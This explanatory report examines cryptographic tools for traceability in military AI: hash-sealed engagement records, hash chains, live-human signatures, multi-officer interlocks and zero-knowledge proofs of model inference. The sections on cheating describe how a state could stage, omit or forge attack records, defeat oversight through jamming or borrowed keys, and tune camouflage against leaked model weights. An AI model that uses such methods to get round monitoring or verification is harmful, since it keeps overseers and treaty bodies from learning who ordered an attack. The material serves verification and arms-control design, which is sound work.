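# Cryptographic proof as a basis for traceability in military AI

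## What is traceability in military AI, and why does secrecy make it hard?

Traceability in military AI is the ability to reconstruct, from reliable records, how people built, approved and used an AI system, and who was responsible at each step. Armed forces use AI to find objects in surveillance video, recognise targets and support planning. When such a system contributes to a mistake, someone has to establish which software was running, what data went into it and which officer acted on the result. Much of this evidence is secret because it includes the system's design, the sensors' quality and the unit's tactics.

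Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting and authenticating information, includes methods for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. An armed force might use these methods to show an outsider that an approved model made a particular identification, while keeping the model secret. How useful this would be depends on how traceability is defined, which the official texts leave fairly open.

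### The official principles and their standing in 2026

The term "traceable" entered US policy through the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel whose 2019 *DIB AI Principles supporting document* lists it as one of five principles for military AI, alongside responsible, equitable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense adopted all five in February 2020. Its *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* describes AI as traceable when "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". The methods, data sources, design procedure and documentation should also be transparent and auditable.

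Read literally, the principle mostly concerns what insiders understand. It gives outsiders no right to evidence, and its phrase about operational methods is the closest it comes to requiring a record of each use. A force with excellent manuals and well-trained engineers could satisfy it without being able to reconstruct any of its strikes.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy has a similar list. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke et al., 2025) summarises it as lawfulness, responsibility, accountability, explainability, traceability, reliability, governability and bias mitigation. NATO combines explainability and traceability in one principle, under which AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent. It leaves the checking to the alliance, the member state or both, so a state may end up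 as the only judge of its own traceability. NATO revised the strategy in July 2024 and kept the principles.

In the United States, the 2020 principles formally remain in place. The Department of Defense reaffirmed them in a memorandum of May 2021. In *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, still described the department's "Responsible AI" programme as the means of implementing them. But in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now calls the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy that does not mention them. Under the heading "Responsible AI", the Department of War (2026) instead asks for models without ideological "tuning" and without vendors' restrictions on lawful military use, and tells its AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line. A monthly "Barrier Removal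 Board" may waive requirements not set by statute. The 2020 principles rest on a secretary's memorandum, so they seem to have no statutory protection against such a waiver.

The same strategy calls for deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This makes traceability more necessary, because if the model in a system changes every few weeks, someone needs to record which model was in use at any given time.

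President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) on June 5, 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The memorandum sets out four properties for national-security AI: reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It does not list traceability, but one of its requirements is effectively about it. No company or adversary may have the ability to materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. To enforce that, the government has to be able to tell whether today's model is the one it accepted. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, whose current version dates from January 2023 (the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023)).

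The Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI is also short of staff, with three of its ten authorised posts filled as of February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). GAO found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 implementation plan were unfinished in April (Bureaucracy Times, *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets*, 2026). GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). Ten projects are too few to generalise from, given that the department had reported 378 by February, but the responses matter because cryptography can only protect outputs that someone has captured.

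### Records of building, records of use, and understanding

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and which delivered its final report in March 2021, had earlier tied traceability more closely to records. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), part of the commission's work on ethics, adopted the Pentagon's definition of "traceable" and added "auditable". A system is auditable if people can query it at each stage of its life and get information that shows whether it complied with policy, standards or regulations.

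Horvitz and colleagues argued for such audit trails because principles are hard to turn into concrete actions, and no secretary of defense or intelligence director had endorsed common standards for building AI that would satisfy them. Machine learning can also fail in ways that older software did not, and the causes can enter at many points, from an ambiguous requirement or a coding error to training data that an enemy has tampered with. An investigator who has only the finished software may be unable to tell these causes apart. Horvitz and colleagues also wanted developers to publish their documentation as far as feasible, though developers of a system that recognises targets may be able to publish little of it.

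People use "traceability" for at least three things here, and they come apart in practice.

Traceability in military AI can mean three things. The first is a record of how a system was made: its training data, the design decisions, the tests and their results, and the signature of whoever accepted it. The second is a record of what the system did on a particular day, with its inputs, its outputs and the human commands around them. The third is human understanding of why the system gave a particular answer. Anneken and colleagues, who work for the German defence company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, include all three in their definition. They want users, designers and developers to understand both a result and the process behind it, and they tie traceability to accountability and hence to monitoring, auditing and logging.

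One of their invented scenarios shows how understanding a software's output differs from having a record of it. Software on a submarine cannot decide whether a vessel in the periscope image is military or civilian. The vessel is a fishing boat, and a heat map laid over the image shows that the software's confidence in "military" came largely from a harpoon on the boat. A perfect log would contain the image, the scores and the time, but it would not identify the harpoon as a reason for the scores.

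Cryptography can protect records of how a model was built and used, but it does little to explain the model's outputs. A proof that a model returned a certain score doesn't show why it did so, or whether the reason was a good one.

### One strike and four claims about it

Suppose an armed drone is circling over a road. Its computer runs a target-recognition model, a neural network that labels objects in the camera's images. At 14:07 the model labels a parked vehicle "missile launcher" with a score of 0.91. The force has set the display threshold at 0.85, so the label appears on the operator's screen. An officer at the ground station approves a strike and the drone fires. Two days later, people from a nearby village report that the vehicle was a drilling truck.

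The force might want to prove, or others might want it to prove, the following:

1. The model that ran was version 4.2, which the force had approved for this drone.
2. The model ran on this image, from this drone's camera, and returned this label and this score.
3. This officer approved the strike, and did so before the drone fired.
4. Version 4.2 had passed the required tests, for instance a maximum error rate on images of civilian vehicles.

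All four can be true even if the vehicle was a drilling truck. But they would help show where the failure occurred. If version 4.1 was running, somebody botched an update. If version 4.2 had never passed the test on civilian vehicles, investigators would look at whoever released it.

### Who asks, and what they may not see

| Who asks | What they want to know | What stays hidden from them |
|---|---|---|
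| The state's own commanders and investigators | Who approved the strike, and what was on the screen | Little, if they hold clearances; perhaps a vendor's model or an agency's sources |
| A military buying from a company | Whether the delivered model is the one that passed the tests | The company's model internals and training data |
| An ally | Whether a partner's strike followed the rules they share | Sensor quality, tactics, intelligence from third countries |
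| A court | What the officer knew, and when | Classified exhibits, at least in open session |
| A treaty body | Whether a state keeps to an agreed limit, such as human approval of every attack | Designs, numbers and locations of weapons |
| A rival state | Whether its opponent keeps to that limit | Nearly everything |

Those asking are in very different positions. A cleared investigator from the same armed force can usually open the files, so cryptography adds only some assurance that nobody has altered them. A rival will never get the files, so it has to judge any claim without seeing the model, the image or the order, and it has every reason to suspect a trick.

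The buyer is an unusual case because it and the seller each have something to keep from the other. The company does not want to hand over its model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) because a competitor could use them to copy the product. The military does not want to hand over its test images because they reveal what its sensors can see. A company that had the images could also tune the model to them, and a good score would then mean little.

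Some of this secrecy has a sound security reason. Among the features that expose machine learning to attack, Horvitz and colleagues list the ability to probe a model with many queries and to get information about its parameters. An enemy with the weights of version 4.2 could test thousands of paint patterns on a computer until one brought a real launcher's score below 0.85. Even the threshold is sensitive, because an enemy who knows it knows how much camouflage is enough. Yet Horvitz and colleagues want developers to document thresholds, because choosing one means deciding how many false alarms to accept in exchange for fewer misses. An investigator needs the threshold for the same reason an enemy wants it, which is that it determines which scores count as a detection.

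### Why an ordinary log is not enough

An obvious way to provide traceability is to keep a log. The drone unit stores a file on its own server, with one line for each event that records the time, model version, label, score and name of the approving officer. This works well for everyday purposes, such as finding out why a system crashed.

An ordinary log is poor evidence when the unit that keeps it is under suspicion. Anyone with administrator rights can change "4.1" to "4.2", add an approval that nobody gave, or delete a line without leaving a gap, then set the file's date to whatever they like. They can also leave the log intact and hand over only the pages that help them. An outsider can't tell the result from a complete, unaltered log, and so has no more reason to believe it than to believe the unit's word.

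This also hurts honest units. A unit that did everything right can only offer a file it could have written after the fact, which is no better evidence than a dishonest unit could produce.

A U.S. Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the person operating an AI tool and their chain of command, not the software, are responsible for its lawful use. If so, the most important records are those of what these people did, and the same chain of command keeps those records.

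The older remedies are for the unit to send a copy of every entry to an outside body as it is written, or to let outside investigators copy its disks. Either works if the outsider is allowed to see the contents, but allies, treaty bodies and rivals are not. The unit needs something it can hand over today that commits it to the contents without revealing any of them.

### The tools

A hash comes close to that. It is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any bit of the data changes, and from which nobody can practically recover the data. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns any file, even a model of many gigabytes, into 64 characters. For "hello" they begin 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" they begin 185f8db3. The drone unit could send the hash of its 14:07 image to an inspector that same afternoon. If the unit produces an image a year later, the inspector can compute its hash and compare it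 with the one sent earlier. If the unit has changed even one pixel, the two hashes will differ.

Hashes have a weak spot when the data are easy to guess. If a log entry can only be "approved" or "refused", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. A commitment repairs this. It is a short value that fixes hidden data, so that the owner can open the data or prove things about them later but cannot change them. A simple way to make one is to join the data *m* to a long random number *r* and hash the two together:

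*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". An outsider who guesses "approved" cannot check the guess without *r*, so cryptographers call the commitment hiding. It is also binding, because the owner cannot practically find a different *r* and *m* that give the same *c*. The drone unit could publish a commitment to its threshold before the mission and later open it to a judge alone by giving the judge *r* and the number 0.85. If the judge computes the same *c* that the unit published, the judge knows that the unit did not pick the number after the event.

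A digital signature is used to tie data to a person, which neither of these tools does. It is a code showing that the holder of a particular secret key approved particular data. The officer at the ground station has a secret key, say on a smart card, and everyone else has the matching public key. The officer signs the order "strike target 17". Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but it is practically impossible to produce one without the secret key. If someone changes the 17 to an 18, the check fails. The signature shows only that someone used the officer's key, so it would look the same if a colleague had borrowed the card.

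Hardware can also sign a statement about the software it is running, which is called attestation. In a typical design, the manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip. When the drone's computer starts, the chip hashes the software as it loads. An inspector sends a new random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. The inspector then compares the hash with that of the approved version 4.2. The random number prevents the drone from replaying an answer it recorded last month, when the right software was installed. The inspector has to trust the chip and its maker, which may be harder for a rival state than for the state that bought the chip.

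These tools let the owner fix, sign and open data. If the verifier can never be allowed to see the data but still wants to know that something about them is true, the owner can use a zero-knowledge proof, which the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. The prover, the party that holds the secrets and makes the claim, convinces the verifier that a precise statement is true without revealing anything else about the secrets.

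A standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Anna can see the colours. Ben is colour-blind and suspects the balls are the same. Ben takes one in each hand, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna has to say whether he swapped them. They repeat this twenty times.

If the balls differ, Anna answers correctly every time. This illustrates completeness, which means that an honest prover with a true statement passes the check. If the balls are the same, she can only guess, with an even chance of being right in each round, so her probability of passing all twenty rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. This illustrates soundness, which means that a false statement passes only with negligible probability. Ben can make that probability as small as he likes by adding rounds. Zero knowledge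 means that he learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. He does not find out which ball is red. Each correct answer tells him only whether he swapped the balls, which he already knew, so he could have written out the whole exchange himself.

For the drone, the force would publish one commitment to the weights of version 4.2 and another to the image. It would then prove that the committed model, run on the committed image, returns "missile launcher" with a score of 0.91. This is a proof of inference, and the verifier sees neither the weights nor the image. A different zero-knowledge proof could show that the same committed model stayed under the permitted error rate on a committed set of test images. The officer's approval needs a signature, and attestation is needed to show what the drone's computer had actually loaded. The camera also needs to sign the image, because a proof of inference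 would be equally valid for an image of a different vehicle on a different road.

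## How can sealed records show that a human ordered an attack?

To show that an officer approved a strike before the drone fired, a military needs a record, sealed the same day, of what the officer saw and did. In 2013, two arms-control researchers proposed such a scheme for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want autonomous weapons banned. Their proposed treaty would still allow weapons that a person controls remotely. Compliance would be hard to verify because the same drone can be remotely controlled or autonomous, and changing it from one to the other may take only a software switch. Inspectors would have to read the weapon's code to find the switch, which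 armed forces would consider far too intrusive. Even after an inspection, the owner could load a different version the next day.

Nuclear missiles are easier to inspect than autonomous weapons because inspectors can look for physical differences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Russian missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside but carried different warheads. A treaty banned only the SS-20. An autonomous mode in software leaves no comparable physical difference to measure. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking what a weapon had done after an attack, instead of trying to establish what it could do.

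### The 2013 scheme

1. The console from which the operator controls the weapon stores what the operator sees and does. This includes the video on the screen, the commands, a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes for the operator and the responsible commander, who may be the same person.
2. The stretch of data just before and during the choice of target and the command to attack becomes the engagement record. The state keeps it.
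3. A device on the console stores the record's hash and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software are public. The hash and the time stamp together form the use-of-force identifier.
4. The console box sends the identifier over the weapon's ordinary communication link to another glass box on the weapon, which stores it. The weapon box also notes when the weapon fires and stores a hash of the weapon's own data.
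5. Inspectors from a treaty body visit from time to time, check that the boxes work and sit where they should, and copy the identifiers into an archive.
6. If evidence later suggests that a weapon acted on its own, the treaty body asks the state for the record of that attack, computes its hash and compares it with the archived one.

Until step 6, the treaty body holds only identifiers. Video varies too much for anyone to guess it from its hash, unlike a one-word log entry. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who broke into the archive would find only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the time stamps beside them are readable. A full list would show how often and at what hours a force attacked by remote control, which some forces would regard as useful intelligence.

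### One attack, with invented times

In the drone strike on the supposed missile launcher, the traces might look like this:

| Time | Event | Where the trace ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 14:07:10 | The model labels the vehicle "missile launcher" | Engagement record |
| 14:08:31 | The operator selects the vehicle as the target | Engagement record |
| 14:08:40 | The officer gives the command to attack | Engagement record; time stamp in the console box |
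| 14:08:41 | The console box stores the hash, 7be1…, and sends the identifier to the drone | Both glass boxes |
| 14:08:44 | The missile leaves the drone | Weapon box |

Three weeks later, inspectors copy the identifiers. The following March, the treaty body asks for the record of this attack. If the unit hands over the original, its hash is 7be1… and the check succeeds.

Now suppose someone in the unit rewatches the video and notices a drilling mast visible for two seconds. They cut out those two seconds and hand over the rest. The hash of the shortened record is c94a…, and the check fails. The failure doesn't show what changed or who changed it, and a damaged disk would have the same effect. But the unit can't pass off the shortened video as the record it sealed that day.

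The order of the two time stamps is a separate check. The command came at 14:08:40 and the shot at 14:08:44, so the command could have caused the shot. If the weapon box had recorded the shot at 14:08:37, the command could not have caused it. This order is necessary for human control but doesn't prove it, since the drone could have made its own decision at 14:08:42. The identifier in the weapon box also shows that this drone was in contact with this console around the time of the attack.

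The comparison relies on two clocks in two places. A four-second gap leaves room for some clock error, but a half-second gap might not. The order in which things reach the drone can't replace the clocks, because the console can hash the record only once it is complete, and the missile may already have left by then.

### Altmann's revisions

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, revised the scheme when around 40 countries had armed drones. The main change is that the treaty body would see nothing until a record no longer mattered to the fighting, which could take months, though probably not much more than a year. Altmann also suggested that states copy their identifiers to a national server, from which the treaty body could download them over a secure channel without waiting for an inspection.

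The treaty body would choose attacks to check at random, or challenge a state about a particular one. It might issue a challenge if a weapon seemed to react faster than a human could, or if a swarm split into more independent groups than the available operators could plausibly control.

A cheating state has to prepare each false record at the time of the attack, before it knows which records the treaty body will randomly select. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 remote attacks in a year, 20 of them without human control, and the treaty body examines the records of 50. The chance that at least one of the 20 is in the sample is about 64%. That risk would deter many governments, provided that an examination would expose a false record.

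Some weapons destroy themselves and their glass boxes when they attack. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station just before it strikes, and that the station then compute and store both hashes. This keeps the data but loses much of the benefit of having two boxes, since a forger would need to control only the station. In a war fought with expendable drones, this exception could cover a large share of attacks.

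Altmann expected the technology to be cheap. Armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks, and the hashing software exists, so they would mainly have to add the boxes and a way to read them. But the boxes, the link to the treaty body and the rules for self-destroying weapons still needed development and testing.

There is also no treaty body. In 2026, government experts in Geneva were still working towards a possible mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons, according to Asia Times. The German research institute GIGA argues that voluntary measures are clearly insufficient without treaty obligations and verification. In the interim, Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary hold the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording is authentic. A state could set this up unilaterally, for example to defend itself against false accusations.

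### Hash chains and missing records

A hash reveals a change to a record, but it gives no sign that another record has disappeared. A hash chain helps with this. Each new entry in the log includes the hash of everything before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the chain's value before that entry. If the console box made 40 entries in June and someone removed entry 17, the value stored with entry 18 would no longer match the entries before it. Gubrud and Altmann did not describe such a chain, but a glass box could easily keep one.

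The chain alone does not stop someone who controls the whole log. They can remove entry 17 and recompute every later value, which leaves a shorter but consistent chain. Depositing the latest value with an outsider, which cryptographers call anchoring, makes such changes detectable. If the treaty body received *h*₄₀ on June 30, the recomputed chain will not match that value, and the mismatch will reveal the deletion. Entries made after June 30 can still be rewritten until the next deposit, so a force that deposits every hour leaves a much smaller gap than one that waits for quarterly inspections. This is a good reason, apart from convenience, to prefer Altmann's national server to periodic visits.

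*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a commercial system that uses a signed hash chain to record each action a company's AI agents request and whether the company's policy allowed it. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone who held an earlier copy could detect the change.

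Oswal and Cadeddu also warn that a set of valid records may be incomplete. Suppose the drone unit hands over entries 1 to 37 for June. Every signature is valid and every link fits, but entries 38 to 40 are missing, and nothing in the first 37 reveals this. To detect the gap, the treaty body needs the anchored value for the end of the month, or at least a signed count. Oswal and Cadeddu first made the mistake of treating such sets as complete. They now treat a set as incomplete whenever their software cannot determine whether it is complete.

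One of their checking programs verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. Treaty inspectors would therefore do well to test a glass box by feeding it a test record, since an indicator light proves very little. They also found that signing takes time, so a system can respond faster if it acts first and signs shortly afterwards. Until the entry is signed, someone may be able to alter it unnoticed. Weapon designers would be under strong pressure to accept this delay in signing.

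### How a state might cheat

The cases so far assume that the records were true when the glass box sealed them. But a state that wants to hide an autonomous attack can stage the record before the glass box seals it. The drone picks its own target, the console shows a suitable video, and a soldier presses the button on cue. Every hash will match, because a matching hash shows only that the record hasn't changed since it was sealed.

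Under the scheme, a state has to create a false record within moments of the shot, before it knows whether anyone will complain about the attack. The records of the screen, the operator's hands, the commands and the weapon's data all have to agree. Faking the record of one attack may not be hard, but faking hundreds would require many soldiers, any of whom could reveal it. Gubrud and Altmann's proposed treaty would oblige soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. A more common problem may be the soldier who does order the attack but presses the button without really looking, and whose record looks just like a careful soldier's.

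A state could also omit an attack from its records. The weapon box should reveal this, because it would contain a record of a shot with no identifier from any console. Gubrud and Altmann leave open whether the box detects the shot itself or relies on a signal from the weapon. A state that has rewritten the weapon's software could suppress that signal, so only a box with its own sensor offers much protection. Altmann also proposes collecting witness accounts and searching the internet for signs of violations, which could turn up a strike that has no identifier. If the state admits the strike but reports that it has lost the record, the hash can't restore it, and the treaty would have to specify what inspectors may conclude from the loss.

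Operators can lend each other their keys, so a record that a key was used doesn't prove who used it. Gubrud and Altmann propose storing the identity codes in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work, and making each holder accountable for the key at all times. The camera would show the operator's hands but might not show who the operator was. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and aim only for evidence that is hard to forge.

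Unregistered weapons have no glass boxes. The treaty would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, and Gubrud and Altmann argue that a state could hardly hide the large-scale testing that powerful autonomous weapons need. This argument seemed more convincing in 2013. Russia and Ukraine have since each fielded more than a million drones, and a crude autonomous weapon may need little testing. The argument is still somewhat convincing for complex systems such as coordinated swarms, but undeclared programmes remain a serious weakness of any scheme that relies on registration.

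Jamming can also leave an honest state unable to prove that a human ordered an attack. Suppose the officer gives the command at 14:08:40 and the enemy jams the link a moment later. The drone has received its order and flies on, but the identifier never arrives. The weapon box then records a shot with no matching identifier, exactly as if the drone had acted alone. According to InDepthNews' *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control*, such disruption is why drones that keep moving towards their targets after losing contact are useful. The problem is worse with drones that destroy themselves, because they also need the link to send their final data.

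Gubrud and Altmann would require a commander who lacks the information to tell combatants from civilians to hold fire, and an operator to refuse a system that does not give positive control. These rules would prevent many attacks over a jammed link, so an army under heavy jamming would have reason to reject them. They also don't help when the drone received the order just in time. In that case, the console box still holds the hash and the time of the command, so the state has some evidence, but only from its own side of the link. Altmann acknowledged in 2024 that cheating and the defences against it still needed systematic study.

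### Forensics without the state's cooperation

The treaty body has no record to check if a state refuses to join the treaty or to hand one over. According to Asia Times, The New York Times reported that a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, killing three civilians, and that AI decided where and when to strike. A sealed record could show whether a human ordered that strike only if Russia had agreed in advance to keep one.

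In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) looks for evidence of autonomy on the battlefield. Observers could measure how fast weapons react, and watch whether a large group of drones adapts to events in ways that human operators could not coordinate. The number of drones alone proves little, because hundreds can follow preprogrammed GPS routes. Intelligence services might also intercept orders or discussions about using autonomy.

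The most direct evidence comes from wreckage. A recovered drone may contain flight logs, images and video. If it cannot receive remote commands, that strongly suggests it operated autonomously. An AI chip does not prove autonomy by itself, since a remotely controlled drone may use one to process images. Kallenborn seems to go too far in treating the absence of such a chip as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. Ordinary processors may be enough for simple weapons, and Kallenborn also mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets.

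Kallenborn does not expect forensic examination of drones to resolve every case, because military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and investigators have fewer reference files for them than for commercial models. Wreckage also tends to show what a drone could do, while the dispute is often about what it did. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. A sealed record of the attack would provide evidence about how the drone was used, whereas a recovered Kargu-2 might confirm a capability that Turkey had already acknowledged.

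The two approaches work well together because forensic evidence could give the treaty body grounds for a challenge, and an honest state could answer it with the sealed record. If the state failed to produce a matching record, the wreckage would be stronger evidence.

### Approvals from a live human, or from several officers

A digital signature on the command would tie it to a key, but software can use a key as easily as a person can. *A-Tag* (Gharib, Burns and Zizi, 2026) describes a system that releases a signature only after checking that a live human is holding the device. It is a general design for phones and wearables, but it addresses the possibility that a program approved the strike.

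The device first computes the hash of the file. Then, for one second, its motion sensors measure the tiny involuntary movements that human muscles produce. If the software classifies the movements as human, a secure chip signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. Each new signature requires a new check. A server keeps a log of valid and revoked keys and regularly anchors it to a public ledger, so outsiders can detect if the server shows different versions of the log to different people.

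The whole process took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on an iPhone 14 Pro and a Pixel 6, including one second for the measurement. That delay would be acceptable for a planned strike but not for defence against an incoming missile. In earlier tests of the movement check, the Android version wrongly accepted about nine of 61,000 attempts (0.015%), and the iPhone version wrongly accepted none of 40,000. A-Tag allows ten requests a minute. If the Android rate held for every attempt, a program that kept trying would obtain a signature about every eleven hours, which would be too slow for large-scale automated approval but enough to forge a single approval.

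Gharib and colleagues state that a signature does not show who held the device, whether that person read or understood the file, or when they signed. An armed force would still need the operator's own key and the glass box's clock. A treaty faces a more serious difficulty, because the secure chip protects the key but ordinary A-Tag software enforces the movement check, and the security analysis assumes that nobody can modify or bypass that software. This assumption is reasonable for an officer who wants protection against malware, but much less so if the suspected cheat is the state that owns the device.

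In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose making some attacks depend on several officers. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture attaches machine-readable rules to an AI system. Before the system acts, a component called a legal interlock checks each action against these rules and allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. For a weapon, the rules would include the rules of engagement and the mission plan.

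A force could designate classes of attack that need approval from, for example, a commander and a legal officer. Each officer would have a separate interlock with its own administrator. An interlock releases its share of a credential only if its own verdict is "allow", and the attack can proceed only when the required number of shares are combined. The completed credential is evidence that each required party approved, and one stolen key or hacked console would no longer be enough to produce it. This design would stop the weapon from firing if an approval were missing, whereas Gubrud and Altmann's boxes would reveal the gap months later.

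The design also covers weapons that lose their communications link. Before launch, the commander sets the area, the period and the kinds of target. A chip in the weapon enforces these limits even without contact, and the weapon's authority ends when it reaches any of them. The weapon sends back its records when the link returns. Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

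Gubrud and Altmann would not count this kind of advance approval as human control. Their treaty requires a person to select the target and decide to attack each time force is used. A drone that chose its own target within a pre-approved area would violate the treaty, even if a flawless record showed that two officers had approved the mission plan. Sealed records can help enforce either rule, but governments would first have to agree on which approval counts.

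Much of the architecture is untested. Blycha and colleagues describe its preventive powers as design claims, and they do not yet have simulation results or a formal threat model. They note that an officer can approve without evaluating anything, that an interlock might forge or suppress its own records, and that two parties might collude. Collusion is an obvious concern when both officers serve the same state, because separate approvals protect that state from a rogue officer better than they protect other states from its government.

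### Proving one fact about a sealed record

In both versions of Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, checking a hash requires the complete record, including the video and everything it reveals about the sensors. Gubrud and Altmann wanted the state to be able to "selectively reveal verified details", but a single hash over the whole record does not allow this.

The console box could seal the video and the commands separately and then combine them:

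*h* = H(H(video) ‖ *c*), where *c* = H(*r* ‖ commands)

Here *c* is a commitment, because the commands are short enough to guess. The state can give the treaty body H(video) and *c*, and the treaty body can confirm that together they produce the archived value *h* without seeing the video or the commands.

The state can then give a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a number *r* and a set of commands that produce *c*. The proof also shows that the commands include an order to attack with the time 14:08:40, and that the signature on that order is valid under one of the public keys on the list of authorised officers. The treaty body learns that an attack order with that time was signed with an authorised key, but not which officer's key it was, what the target was or where the drone was flying. Since the video stays outside the proof, the state doesn't have to prove a hash over a large video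 file, which would take a lot of computation.

Full records are delayed by several months because they might help an enemy. A proof reveals so little that it could be provided within days, and the treaty body could ask for one after every attack instead of relying on a sample. But the proof would not include the film of the operator's hands, so a borrowed key would be harder to spot. The treaty body might therefore accept proofs for most attacks and still demand the full record of a few.

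The state could prove other facts in the same way if the box sealed the relevant data. For example, if the box had also sealed the model's output, the state could prove that the score on the officer's screen was above the display threshold without revealing either number. To prove that version 4.2 had produced that score from the drone's image, the state would have to include the model's calculation in the proof.

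## How can one prove which model made a decision without revealing the model?

A target-recognition model reaches a score such as 0.91 through millions or billions of multiplications and additions, and a proof of inference has to cover all of them. The verifier cannot repeat the calculation without the weights and the image, so the prover turns the calculation into equations, commits to the numbers in them and answers random questions about those numbers. If any number is wrong, the prover will almost certainly fail the check.

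### The claim

Let *W* be the model's weights, *x* the image, *f* the function that the network computes and *y* the output. The verifier holds a commitment *c*_W to the weights, a commitment *c*_x to the image, and *y* itself. The prover claims to know *W*, *x* and two random numbers *r*_W and *r*_x such that:

*c*_W = Com(*W*, *r*_W), *c*_x = Com(*x*, *r*_x) and *f*(*W*, *x*) = *y*

Com is the method of making commitments, and the two random numbers hide their contents.

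The prover must show that it knows the weights, not just that suitable weights exist. A commitment reduces gigabytes of weights to a few dozen characters, so many other sets of weights match the same *c*_W. Whatever label one chooses, some of these sets would return it, so a proof that suitable weights exist would be worthless even though nobody can find those other sets.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a valid proof certifies an inference only when the statement being proved binds the model, the input and the computation. Each of the three equations binds one of these.

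The function *f* is usually public. It describes the network's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers and how they connect. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a protocol with committed weights and a public architecture. According to *Jolt Atlas* (2026), proof systems can potentially hide the architecture too. An armed force might want that because the size of the first layer reveals the resolution of the model's input images.

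### From decimals to whole numbers

Neural networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, a computer's version of scientific notation. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the prover first multiplies every value by a power of two and rounds it, a step called quantization. *Bionetta* (2025) gives the example of multiplying 0.2 by −0.3. With a factor of 32, 0.2 becomes 6.4 and rounds to 6, while −0.3 becomes −9.6 and rounds to −10. Their product is −60. Dividing by 1,024 (32 × 32) to undo the scaling gives about −0.0586, while the exact answer is −0.06.

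These whole numbers belong to a finite field. In the simplest kind, the numbers run from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is prime, and then start again at 0, as hours do on a clock. *Bionetta* uses *p* = 9967 in its example, so −10 becomes 9957. Multiplying 6 by 9957 and removing multiples of 9967 leaves 9907, which is −60 in this field. Finite fields are useful for proofs because a polynomial of degree *d* that isn't zero everywhere has at most *d* zeros. Two different polynomials therefore agree at only a few points, so evaluating both at a random point will nearly always show that they differ.

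Wrapping around is also a danger because, if a sum grows past *p*, an equation can hold in the field but be false for ordinary whole numbers. A cheating prover can use this to change the calculation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for language models in which *p* is about 2.1 billion. The sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can exceed 500 million, and other sums in the model get close to 1.1 billion. Solberg therefore proves for every equation that neither side can reach *p*. Rounding more coarsely would keep the numbers smaller but lose accuracy. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) explains that using too few bits causes rounding errors and raises the risk of overflow, while using too many increases the computation needed for the proof.

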